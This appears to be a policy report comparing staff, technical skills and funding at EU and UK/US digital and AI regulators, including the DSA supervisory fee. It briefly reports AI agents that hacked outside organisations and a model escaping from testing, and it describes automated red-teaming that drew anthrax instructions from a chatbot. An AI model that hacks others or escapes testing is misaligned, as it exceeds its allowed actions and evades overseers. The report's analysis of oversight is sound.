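# Staff, Skills and Money at Digital and AI Regulators

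## What regulatory capacity is and which bodies are compared

Digital and AI regulators are the public bodies that enforce laws on personal data, online platforms and advanced artificial intelligence. Most of these laws are recent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, has applied to the largest services since 2023, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026. A common complaint is that regulators have too few people and too little technical skill to keep up with the companies they supervise, which are among the richest in the world. If that is right, bigger budgets and more hiring would mostly solve the problem, but more staff would change little if the real cause is a weak law or pressure from ministers.

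### Capacity and legal powers

Regulatory capacity means the people, skills, money, tools and access to information with which a public body can use its legal powers. These five parts are poor substitutes for one another. People provide the working hours needed to read what companies submit. Skills determine what those hours can produce, and a team of lawyers will struggle to establish how a video app ranks its clips. Money pays for salaries, contractors, computing time and litigation. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), its yearly account of DSA enforcement costs, mentions tools such as forensic equipment and data rooms. Access to information is what the body can see, from internal emails to an unreleased AI model, whether through a legal demand or a company's goodwill.

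EU law divides regulatory capacity in a similar way. *Creating Cybersecurity Regulatory Mechanisms, as Seen Through EU and US Law* (2025) quotes the AI Act's requirement that member states give their authorities adequate "technical, financial and human resources", as well as infrastructure. Article 50 of the DSA, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV* reproduces, sets much the same requirement for the national coordinators, who supervise the smaller platforms. Neither passage quantifies "adequate" or "sufficient", so a government can under-resource its regulator for years without plainly breaking the rule.

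Regulatory capacity can be defined with or without legal powers. Neudert (2023), in *Regulatory capacity capture*, a study of how the UK's online safety law came about, counts authority as one of four regulatory resources, alongside information, money and organised expertise. That definition suits a study of bargaining between a government and platforms, but it is a poor fit for testing the effect of staff shortages. Weak powers are one of the main alternative explanations for a thin enforcement record, and if capacity included them, "lack of capacity" would be true almost by definition. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) keeps the two apart, with one score for a body's independence and legal authority and another for its funding, staffing and expertise. Neudert also takes from the legal scholar Julia Black the idea that capacity depends both on having resources and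 on conditions that make a body likely to use them. This idea is worth keeping because a regulator can hire engineers and then not use them.

A regulator's statutory powers are a poor guide to its results. Lodge and Mennicken (2017), in *Capacity in regulation*, note that regulators with similar powers have performed rather differently. The Commission's AI Office can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model and impose a fine, but its unit that assesses the most capable models is small. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the staff shortage particularly acute for expertise in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, has a large technical staff but no power to make a company do anything. Lodge and Mennicken would say that AISI has analytical capacity, the ability to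 diagnose and forecast, but lacks the enforcement half of what they call oversight capacity.

### The bodies

The Commission's **DSA team** supervises very large platforms, which are platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Peers (2026) lists Meta, X, Google, TikTok, Temu and Shein among the companies concerned. Only the Commission can enforce the special duties of these services, chiefly to assess and reduce the risks that their design creates. NYU's *Digital Services Act Decoded #1* explains that a national coordinator may enforce the DSA's general duties against them if the Commission does not. The Commission can compel companies to hand over information and admit inspectors, and it can impose interim measures and fines.

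The **AI Office**, also part of the Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, its powers include evaluating models, requesting information and corrective measures, and applying sanctions. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission can withdraw or even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Other units of the Office promote AI in robotics, health and industry, so its total headcount overstates the number of supervisors.

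**Data protection authorities (DPAs)** are the independent national bodies that enforce the GDPR. They can order a company to open its records, stop it from processing personal data and fine it up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. In cross-border cases, the DPA of the country where the company has its main EU establishment acts as lead authority. For many large American firms that country is Ireland, so the Irish DPA in Dublin is responsible for much of Europe's data protection enforcement.

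**Ofcom**, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social media, search and pornography services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful material. It can demand information from companies, commission expert reports at their expense and fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can ask a court to have a service blocked.

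The **AI Security Institute (AISI)** is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release and advises ministers on the risks. Companies give it access by agreement.

The **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** does comparable work within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this report uses the older abbreviation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its remit is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Although access is voluntary, developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according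 to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A separate classified scheme under a 2026 executive order is also voluntary. It asks participating developers to give the government certain models for up to 30 days before selected partners receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

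In the United States, binding rules on frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, come from the states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue for penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Both laws require disclosure, but neither sets up a state laboratory to test the models.

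### How a case runs

A case is easiest to follow from start to finish under the DSA, and the Commission's case against X shows most of the stages. The division of labour among staff follows from what each stage has to produce, as no statute specifies which kind of employee does what.

A regulator's first task is to detect possible breaches, which it learns of from complaints, insiders, researchers, the press and companies' own reports. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. Policy officers sort this information. Data scientists can also look for patterns in platform data, and a regulator without them depends on what others choose to report.

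The next step is a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. The Commission may use its investigatory powers before it opens proceedings, under a DSA article reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. Companies must answer by a deadline and risk penalties for inaccurate or incomplete replies, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA*. Lawyers draft the request, and engineers know which log or test result to ask for and whether the reply answers the question.

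If the replies raise suspicion, the regulator opens a formal investigation. The Commission did so against X in December 2023, relying on X's risk assessment, its transparency report and its answers to an earlier request, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. Opening a case against Snapchat legally transferred the investigation from the Dutch coordinator to the Commission and allowed the Commission to order interim measures, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #8*. This stage demands the most from technical staff, who must work out what an algorithm does from data that the company controls. The DSA team can draw on the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a group of specialists in the Commission's research service.

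Preliminary findings set out the suspected breaches. The company may then inspect the file, reply in writing and offer remedies. The European Board for Digital Services, where the national coordinators sit, also gives its view. Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok* describes this sequence. Lawyers do most of the work at this stage, since they must protect business secrets in the file and answer each of the company's arguments. Technical staff rejoin the case when the company disputes a measurement.

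A decision under the DSA can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. X received the first such fine, €120 million, in December 2025, two years after the case opened. A case can also end with the company offering commitments that the Commission makes binding, as the AliExpress case did in June 2025. Lawyers write the decision, staff with financial training calculate the turnover used to set the fine, and senior officials and commissioners must approve the decision, so politics can influence it.

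In the last stage, companies can appeal a Commission decision to the EU's General Court, and then to the Court of Justice on points of law. They can appeal decisions by DPAs and Ofcom to national courts and tribunals. Litigators lead this work, but they need the staff who gathered the evidence, some of whom may have left by then.

Far more cases enter this process than leave it. For 2025, the European Commission counted more than 80 requests for information, four newly opened proceedings, seven sets of preliminary findings, one binding set of commitments and one fine. These items belong to cases of different ages, so their ratios are not success rates, but they show that a count of fines leaves out most of the work. GDPR cases have an extra step, because the lead authority must submit its draft decision to the other DPAs concerned. AISI and CAISI have no such process. They test a model and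 share the results, and the developer decides what to do about them.

### Why a shortage is hard to prove

A regulator may have fined nobody because it lacks staff, but also because it is cautious, blocked by law, waiting out a slow procedure, under political pressure, or overseeing companies that mostly comply. Outsiders can rarely tell which reason applies, because open investigations are confidential. In the European Commission's *Parliamentary question* (2025), an answer to a member of the European Parliament, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen listed the steps taken in DSA cases but declined to comment on the findings of ongoing investigations.

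Each explanation does, however, predict something different.

| Explanation | What the evidence should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Shortage of capacity | Work piles up at the stage that needs the scarce staff or skill; cases speed up some time after hiring; of two bodies with the same law and similar caseloads, the better-resourced one does more |
| Caution | Investigators finish their work and leaders hold back the decision or prefer dialogue; new staff bring more guidance and letters but few more decisions |
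| Weak or disputed powers | Cases stop where the law runs out or a court intervenes, even at well-staffed bodies |
| Slow procedure | Most of the time goes on reply periods, consultation and coordination, whatever the size of the team |
| Political pressure | Timing follows elections, trade talks or ministers' wishes more closely than workload |
| Compliance | Audits and outside researchers find few breaches |

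Some of these explanations already have current examples. In October 2026 the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. If the Act does not cover such a model, hiring more engineers would not lead to a fine in this case.

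CAISI is an imperfect example of the political explanation. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and its staff report informally to the White House. The same story describes a tiny division with recent departures and no permanent leader. Politics, limited staffing and leadership, or both could explain why it stopped publishing. An unnamed White House official gives a third explanation in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), blaming poor coordination with the Commerce Department for a plan to move three of the centre's senior staff.

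Compliance poses another problem, because regulatory capacity helps to produce it. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that companies have more to lose by breaking the rules where regulators are capable, because those regulators catch more offenders and punish them harder. Strong and weak regulators may therefore both have few cases, so the number of fines cannot distinguish them without an independent measure of how companies behave.

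The explanations can overlap. Governments decide how many staff a regulator gets, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) treats that allocation as a design choice in its own right, so a staff shortage can be a gradual form of political pressure. Low capacity can also result from weak authority as well as cause it. Lodge and Mennicken think it highly unlikely that a regulator will have much capacity where companies can undo its decisions by appealing to politicians or haggling for years in court.

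New laws and new staff also tend to arrive together. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of rules on false information, gives the example of South Korea, where apprehensions rose in 2024 after the police set up a dedicated task force. Legislators changed the law in the same period, and the survey concludes that it is not yet clear which change caused the rise. Such before-and-after comparisons are weak support for the shortage explanation. Stronger support would come from bodies that apply the same law with different resources, as the DPAs do, or from a single regulator whose staff grew while its powers stayed the same.

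## How many people the regulators employ and how many are technical

The public teams that supervise online platforms and advanced AI in Europe are small. The Commission's DSA team had about 138 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025. The AI Office employs more than 140 people, but only about 40 work in its AI safety unit, which assesses the most capable models. Ofcom had 283 people in its Online Safety Group in November 2025. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, over twice the total staff of the AI Office's safety unit.

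The DSA team has grown while its legal powers stayed the same, which makes it a useful test of the shortage explanation. Measuring that growth takes care because the published figures count different things. The figures for the AI Office and AISI have the same problem.

### Why published counts conflict

Headcount is the number of people on staff on a given day, while full-time equivalent (FTE) measures the working time staff supplied over a year. A full-time lawyer who joins on October 1 adds one to the year-end headcount but only a quarter of an FTE to that year's total. A team that is hiring fast therefore looks smaller in FTE than in headcount, even if nobody works part-time.

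Counts also differ in whether they include agency workers, national officials on loan and staff who split their time between two laws. Hiring announcements often give the number of posts a regulator has permission to fill, rather than the number of people it has hired.

Kroet, in *EU Commission ramping up digital platform enforcement*, reported about 81 DSA staff for 2024, 127 in April 2025 and a target of 200 by the end of that year. The European Commission later gave a figure of about 138 FTE for 2025. Because that figure is an average over the year and leaves out part of the work, it does not show that the team added only 11 people after April or missed its target by 62.

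The Commission's figure of 138 staff covers only work paid for by the supervisory fee. That work includes designating and supervising very large platforms, running certain databases and supporting the board of national coordinators. The figure leaves out monitoring national legislation, writing general policy guidance and helping with cases against smaller platforms. The Commission warns in a footnote that 138 is not the total number of its staff who worked on the DSA.

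The same accounts show that the Commission also spent €3.02 million on staff for DSA tasks outside the fee. One FTE cost it about €127,000 for a contract agent and €238,000 for an official or temporary agent, including overheads. The €3.02 million therefore paid for roughly 13 to 24 FTE, which brings the total for 2025 to between 151 and 162.

The year's average also does not show how much the team grew during the year. The Commission recruited 80 people for DSA work in 2025, later than it had planned. If they had arrived evenly through the year, they would have supplied 40 FTE in 2025 and would supply 80 in 2026. The fee-funded total would then rise from 138 to about 178 in 2026 without further hiring, provided that nobody left and all the recruits did fee-funded work. The increase would be larger if the recruits arrived later in the year, and smaller if staff left.

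It is unclear whether the team reached its target of 200. Adding all 80 recruits to the April headcount of 127 gives 207, but some of the 80 had probably joined before April, and some earlier staff will have left. The total also depends on whether the team includes the 26 recruits who went to the Commission's representations, its offices in the member states. The other 54 joined its digital department in Brussels.

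The Commission had expected to spend €29.2 million on fee-funded staff in 2025 but spent €21.2 million. At the year's average cost of about €153,000 per full-time equivalent (FTE), the planned amount would have paid for roughly 190 FTE, so the team had a little over a quarter less working time than budgeted.

The April figure of 127 still circulates in 2026 but is out of date. The figure of 81 may be a yearly average, because Kroet took the 2024 recruitment numbers from the Commission's cost report for that year, which measured staff that way. If so, the team's working time grew by about 70% between 2024 and 2025. If 81 was a headcount, the real growth was probably larger, since a growing team's FTE lags behind its headcount. Either way, the DSA team grew quickly while its legal powers stayed the same, and any effect on its cases should start to show from 2026.

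### The AI Office and its safety unit

The AI Office has grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In 2026, before the Office's enforcement powers began in August, Executive Vice-President Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). Neither total is exact, but the net gain looks closer to 15 than to 35.

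These two numbers do not conflict, since the safety unit is one part of the Office. The figure of 36 is harder to explain. On July 28, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave it for the unit that would use the new powers. It may be an older count or exclude people on loan, or the unit may have lost a few staff. In late September the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, as reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). "About 40" is the best current estimate, and the difference from 36 is too small to affect any conclusion about what the unit can do.

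On July 31, three days after Stan's article, the Commission presented a new enforcement team. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. If all 38 had joined the safety unit, it would have had 75 or more people by the autumn, but the New York Times found about 40. The new staff may not have arrived by then, or they may have gone to other units. The story may also have described the existing safety unit as an addition, since 38 is close to the unit's own size.

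The Office had announced a larger expansion in November 2025. According to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, it planned to hire 53 more staff to centralise enforcement of the AI Act and manage a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out AI systems. Some of those posts are for the sandbox, which helps companies comply and does little to examine frontier models. The 38 people announced in July may be the first of the 53, so adding both figures to the existing 140 would risk counting the same jobs twice. It would also count planned posts as current staff. Until the Commission publishes a new headcount, "more than 140" is the safest figure for the whole Office.

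The number of technical staff is less certain. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit has just over 40 people, so that means at least 21. They may not all have technical jobs, however, because a former engineer may now draft policy. Security specialists are well placed to investigate a model that has hacked another company, but less obviously suited to judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

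Transformer reports that the Commission hired 27 "technology specialists" for the Office in two rounds in 2024, which is the closest available figure to a count of technical staff across the whole Office. Some of them may have left since, and at least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. The Office can also draw on expertise from outside its headcount. Pisonero Hernández notes that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department that the Office belongs to, and that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

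### AISI and CAISI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than tripled its technical staff. An early description on its website gave "over 30 technical staff". By August 2025, according to Transformer, it had about 90 technical staff in a workforce of around 250, which is 36%. The latest official figure is over 100, given both on the institute's current page and in the annual report of DSIT (2026), the UK science department that housed it, for the year to March 2026. Growth therefore seems to have slowed after August 2025, although "over 100" could mean well over 100.

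Official staff counts can be out of date. One of the institute's pages still listed the early figure of "over 30" beside news items from February 2026, when the real number was about three times as high.

AISI's total staff is harder to establish. The last usable figure is 250, reported in August 2025 and now more than a year old. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, but a drop that large is very unlikely, because the technical staff alone numbered over 100 by then. The newspaper probably reported the technical count and left out the policy, operations and strategy teams, which the institute lists separately. The next total may have to come from a different department, because the UK's new government abolished DSIT in the summer of 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*.

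Despite these uncertainties, AISI clearly has more technical staff than the AI safety unit. It has about two and a half times as many if all of the unit's 40 or so staff are technical, and nearly five times as many if only 21 are. This is partly because AISI's technical staff also do research, for example on how to keep AI systems under control, while the safety unit has to supervise companies under a statute.

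There is no comparable figure for CAISI, though the New York Times describes AISI as larger and better funded. Because CAISI is small, the planned move of three of its senior staff to the White House could harm it more than the same loss would harm AISI.

### Ofcom and the data protection authorities

Ofcom had 283 people assigned to its Online Safety Group on November 30, 2025, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2025). A member of the public had asked how many employees worked "directly or indirectly" on online safety. Ofcom replied that the work involved colleagues in many parts of the organisation, but it counted only those in the group. The number of people who spend some time on online safety is therefore higher, by an unknown amount. Ofcom did not divide the 283 by profession, so the number of engineers and data scientists among them is also unknown.

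Ofcom's team is probably larger than the Commission's DSA team, but the published figures don't show by how much. Ofcom's figure of 283 is a headcount near the end of a year, while the Commission's 138 is an average for fee-funded work only. The DSA team's headcount at the end of 2025 may have been well above 138, perhaps close to 200.

Data protection authorities are even harder to compare with these teams. Their staff answer complaints from individuals and oversee employers, hospitals and public bodies as well as technology companies, so total headcount is a poor guide to how many people work on cases against large platforms. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), for example, spent £106.4 million in the year to March 2026, according to its *March 2026 management accounts*. That is more than double the €46.1 million that the Commission spent on all DSA enforcement in 2025, but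 the ICO's remit covers the use of personal data across the whole UK economy, as well as freedom of information requests to public bodies. A useful comparison of the Irish, French and British authorities would need the number of staff each assigns to large technology firms and how many of them are technologists.

### The latest figures

The table gives the most recent usable count for each platform and AI body. It leaves out the data protection authorities, so it cannot show how staffing at the Irish or French authority compares with that of the Commission's teams.

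| Body | Total staff | Technical staff | What it supervises or tests | Date of staff count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA team | About 138 FTE, fee-funded work only | Not given | 24 designated services (December 2025) | Average for 2025 | European Commission |
| AI Office, all units | More than 140 | Not given | 27 companies that signed its code of practice (September 2025) | 2026, before August | Pisonero Hernández; Transformer for the companies |
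| AI safety unit, part of the AI Office | About 40 | More than half, by background | The most capable models of those companies and others | September 2026; technical share from before August | Uuk; Pisonero Hernández for the technical share |
| AISI, last full count | About 250 | About 90 | Advanced models, by agreement | August 2025 | Transformer |
| AISI, latest | No newer total | Over 100 | More than 30 models tested so far | March 2026 | DSIT |
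| CAISI | Smaller than AISI | Not given | Advanced models, mostly by agreement | May 2026 | The New York Times |
| Ofcom, Online Safety Group | 283 | Not given | Services under the Online Safety Act | November 30, 2025 | Ofcom |

The AI safety unit is the only enforcement body for which there is any indication of how many staff are technical, and it is roughly a majority. The European Commission says the DSA team's 2025 recruits included legal officers, policy officers, data scientists and technology specialists, communications officers, auditors and project managers, but it does not say how many of each. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the team's expansion mostly added people who can examine a recommendation algorithm or people who can draft decisions about it.

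### Staff per supervised service

Dividing staff by the number of services gives a rough idea of workload. The DSA team had about 138 FTE in 2025, and at the end of that year the Commission had designated 22 platforms and 2 search engines:

138 FTE ÷ 24 services = 5.75 FTE per service

This is an average, and a misleading one in several ways.

Google runs five of the services (Maps, Play, Search, Shopping and YouTube) and Meta runs two (Facebook and Instagram). Counting each of those firms once leaves at most 19 companies, or at least 7.3 FTE for each. Whether it is better to count staff per company or per service depends on the task. One team of lawyers can deal with Google's legal department on several cases, but an engineer who understands YouTube's recommendations has learned little about how Google Maps works.

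Staff are spread unevenly across services, because a service under investigation takes up far more of their time than one that only files its yearly reports. The Commission opened 19 formal proceedings between 2023 and the end of 2025. Some of the 138 FTE also worked on databases or supported the board of national coordinators, so on average fewer than 5.75 were available to investigate each service.

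However, the figure of 138 excludes outside help. In 2025 the Commission took on 12 agency workers with legal, policy, data science and secretarial profiles, and signed nine contracts for technical support on subjects such as financial scams and the protection of minors. It also paid the EU's intellectual property office and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency for their expertise.

The ratio also counts lawyers and data scientists alike, although the number of technical staff is the relevant figure in a dispute over what an algorithm does. If the DSA team had the same technical share as AISI, 36%, it would have about 50 technical FTE, or two per service. The true figure is probably lower because the team mainly produces legal decisions.

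The number of services has also changed. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 and has since designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, as Uuk reports. With these two added and none removed, 138 FTE would be 5.3 per service. But the team has grown since 2025, so the current ratio may be higher than 5.75.

The AI Office's ratio of staff to companies depends mainly on which staff one counts. Transformer reports that 27 companies had signed the Office's code of practice by mid-September 2025. The code is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety unit has 40 people, or about 1.5 per signatory. Counting all 140 of the Office's staff gives 5.2, which is close to the DSA ratio but includes people whose job is to promote AI. The number of companies to count is also uncertain, because the Act binds developers that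 did not sign, while the safety unit concentrates on the most capable models, which only some signatories make. If ten companies made such models, the unit would have four people for each, which is still a small team to oversee a leading developer, especially as some of the four would not be technical.

AISI supervises no companies, so the nearest equivalent is the number of models it has tested. It has over 100 technical staff and tested more than 30 models between its creation in November 2023 and March 2026, an average of about 13 a year. That is roughly 3.3 technical staff per model over the whole period, or nearly eight for each model tested in a year, though many of them work on research instead of testing. Automation also makes staff numbers a weaker guide to output. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts use a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts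 until it gave instructions for making anthrax, and a larger team would not necessarily have done this faster.

The three ratios cannot be ranked because permanently supervising a platform, overseeing a company that has signed a code and testing a model for a few weeks involve very different amounts of work. The ratios are more useful for tracking one body over time, as long as it keeps counting in the same way. The DSA team comes closest to meeting that condition, since the Commission has to report its costs and staffing every year.

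## Where the money comes from and what limits it

A regulator's source of funding affects how large it can grow and who can put pressure on it. The Commission's DSA team finished 2025 with €15.7 million unspent, more than a quarter of what platforms had paid for its work that year. Few regulators have a surplus like this. Most data protection authorities must ask their government for the money to hire anyone, and the US centre that tests advanced AI models depends on Congress to fund it each year.

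### Who pays and who gets the fines

Levies on companies pay for the DSA team and for Ofcom's online safety work. A levy makes it politically easy for these teams to grow, because taxpayers do not bear the cost. In the EU, the Commission may spend the levy only on supervising the platforms that pay it, so finance ministers save nothing by cutting it. The drawback is that the payers are rich and some contest their bills in court every year, although the companies cannot bargain over the total.

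Ofcom charges services whose worldwide revenue exceeds a threshold set by ministers. Because the test is revenue, a large service that loses money still has to pay. The next part covers the Commission's fee, which works differently.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gets most of its money from a yearly fee on organisations that use personal data. The fee rises with an organisation's size but is capped at a few thousand pounds, so a very large technology company pays no more than any other large employer, and no single payer has leverage over the regulator. But the ICO's income depends on how many organisations pay and on the rates ministers set, so it doesn't rise when the ICO takes on a hard case against a large platform.

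Most other data protection authorities in Europe depend on money voted in the national budget. The GDPR also applies to ministries, so an authority may have to investigate the government that proposes its budget. That government can easily weaken enforcement without changing the law by keeping the authority's budget flat.

AISI is funded from a UK department's budget, and the AI Office from the EU's. Such funding can grow quickly when ministers care about a subject, and it can be cut just as quickly. Unlike the DSA, the AI Act has no supervisory fee, so developers do not pay for the AI Office to supervise them. In the United States, Congress decides each year how much CAISI may spend.

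The team that imposes a fine generally does not keep it. Fines under the DSA and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models go into the general EU budget. Ofcom and the ICO pass their fines to the UK Treasury, although the ICO may keep a limited amount to cover legal costs. Fines from other data protection authorities usually go to the national treasury, and AISI and CAISI cannot fine anyone. These arrangements remove the incentive to fine companies for the income, but they also mean that a large fine gives the regulator no extra money to defend it on appeal. X's €120 million fine, nearly three times the spending covered by platforms' fees in 2025, added no posts to the DSA team.

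### How the supervisory fee is calculated

According to the European Commission (2024), the general EU budget covered the DSA's costs from November 2022 to the end of 2023, and the fee took over from 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (European Commission, 2023) sets the rules for the fee.

The Commission collects each year's supervision fees before the year begins. By June 30 it publishes an estimate of the next year's supervision costs, including staff, software, contractors and travel. Companies send in their accounts by August 31. The Commission tells each company its provisional fee by September 30, allows two weeks for comments and adopts a final decision by November 30. Payment is due by December 31.

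The total is divided according to users and time. Each service has a coefficient, U, based on its average monthly users in the EU. A service with 45 to 54.9 million users has a U of 1, and each further 10 million adds 0.2, so a service with 100 million users has a U of 2. A second number, T, is the share of the year for which the service was subject to the special duties, which start four months after the company is notified of its designation. Before any cap, the fee for a service is:

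fee = total estimated cost × (U × T for that service) ÷ (sum of U × T for all services)

The fee is capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide profit in the previous financial year, or of the whole group's profit if the company belongs to one. This is the maximum, although The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025) describes it as the fee itself. A company that does not send in its accounts loses the cap for that year.

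The Commission still collects the full total. When the cap reduces one company's fee, the others pay the difference in proportion to their own U × T, and the calculation repeats if that pushes another company over its cap. A company with no profit has a cap of zero and pays nothing.

The following invented example has three companies with one service each and a total cost of €3.7 million. Companies A and C are profitable enough to stay below their caps.

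| Company | Users | U | T | Fee before the cap | Fee if B's group earns €1 billion | Fee if B's group makes a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 million | 1 | 1 | €1.00 million | €1.88 million | €2.18 million |
| B | 100 million | 2 | 1 | €2.00 million | €0.50 million | €0 |
| C | 70 million | 1.4 | 0.5 | €0.70 million | €1.32 million | €1.52 million |

Company B has the most users and may need the most supervision, yet in the last column its smaller competitors pay for all of it. Real companies could now be in the same position. The Commission designated ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI and Roblox both lost money in 2025. While they keep losing money, their services will add to the team's work without adding to its income. A levy on AI developers would have the same gap if it used the same cap, because some leading developers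 have run at a loss for years.

The cap decides who pays, but at present it does not limit how much the Commission can collect. To raise €54.8 million, the amount charged for 2026, the companies need combined profits of about €110 billion:

€54.8 million ÷ 0.0005 = €109.6 billion

Google's parent company and Meta together earned more than that in 2024. The size of the DSA team therefore depends mainly on what the Commission estimates it will need and whether it can spend the money.

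### The 2025 underspend

So far the Commission has not been able to spend all of it. The table shows each year's planned costs, the fees charged for that year and actual spending.

| Year of supervision | Planned costs | Fees charged, a year earlier | Spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €45.2 million | €45.2 million | €45.8 million | €0.5 million deficit |
| 2025 | €58.2 million | €58.2 million | €42.6 million | €15.7 million surplus |
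| 2026 | €54.3 million | €54.8 million | Not yet reported | Not yet reported |
| 2027 | €58.5 million | €42.9 million (estimate) | – | – |

The 2025 surplus included €8.1 million budgeted for staff, which went unspent because recruits arrived later than planned. The other €7.6 million came from lower spending on items such as IT, travel and board meetings. At 2025 rates, the unspent staff money would have paid about 64 contract agents (staff on fixed-term or lower-graded contracts) or about 34 officials for a full year.

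The staff bill itself can be checked against the unit costs that the European Commission publishes. In 2025 the fee paid for the working time of about 34 officials and temporary agents, 92 contract agents and 12 national experts on loan from member states:

(34 × €237,657) + (92 × €126,839) + (12 × €132,180) = €21.34 million

The Commission reported €21.15 million. The difference is less than 1%, as expected from rounding the staff numbers. Officials and temporary agents supplied a quarter of the working time but accounted for 38% of the cost, so the number of people a given fee can employ depends heavily on the mix of contracts.

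The team had already underspent on staff in 2024. Staff costs that year were €6.8 million below plan, a shortfall of about a third of the staff budget, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)150* (2025). Total spending was still slightly over budget because the Commission spent €7.3 million more than planned on everything else, including outside contracts and IT. In 2025 it underspent on both staff and other costs.

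The two sets of accounts also show that total spending fell while more of it went to the team's own staff. Fee-funded staff costs rose from €12.6 million to €21.2 million, and other fee-funded costs fell from €33.2 million to €21.4 million. The 2024 accounts confirm that the figure of 81 staff for that year was a yearly average, so the team's working time did grow by about 70%.

Part of the fall in other costs may be an accounting effect. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency received €7 million in 2024 and €1 million in 2025. The Commission counts a contract's cost in the year it commits the money, even if it pays later. A large agreement signed in 2024 could therefore have covered work done in 2025, so the drop is not good evidence that the centre did less work.

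Staff money went unspent for two years, so a shortage of funds is unlikely to explain slow DSA cases in that period. The team was short of people, but a larger fee would not have brought recruits in sooner. Money may become a tighter limit as hiring catches up. The European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation of the amount* (2025) put the need for 2026 at 270 full-time equivalents, almost double the 2025 figure, but set aside only €34.8 million, which would pay for about 217 with the same mix of contracts as in 2025. The Commission deliberately budgeted for less because it assumed some people would work only part of the year.

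The target for 2027 is again 270 people, according to the European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation of the amount* (2026). The staff budget rises to €40.4 million, enough for about 246 full-time equivalents with the same mix of staff, so the Commission still does not expect to have 270 people at work for the whole year.

The Commission returns any surplus to the platforms by lowering their fee two years later. It therefore plans to charge only €42.9 million in 2026 for its work in 2027, 22% less than it charged the year before. Planned spending for 2027 is higher than for 2026, and the 2025 surplus covers what the fee does not. The rule stops the Commission from building up a reserve, for example to pay for a year with unusually heavy litigation. If it overspends, it can recover the money from the platforms, but also only two years later. The small deficit from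 2024 added €0.5 million to the 2026 fee.

### The court cases over the fee

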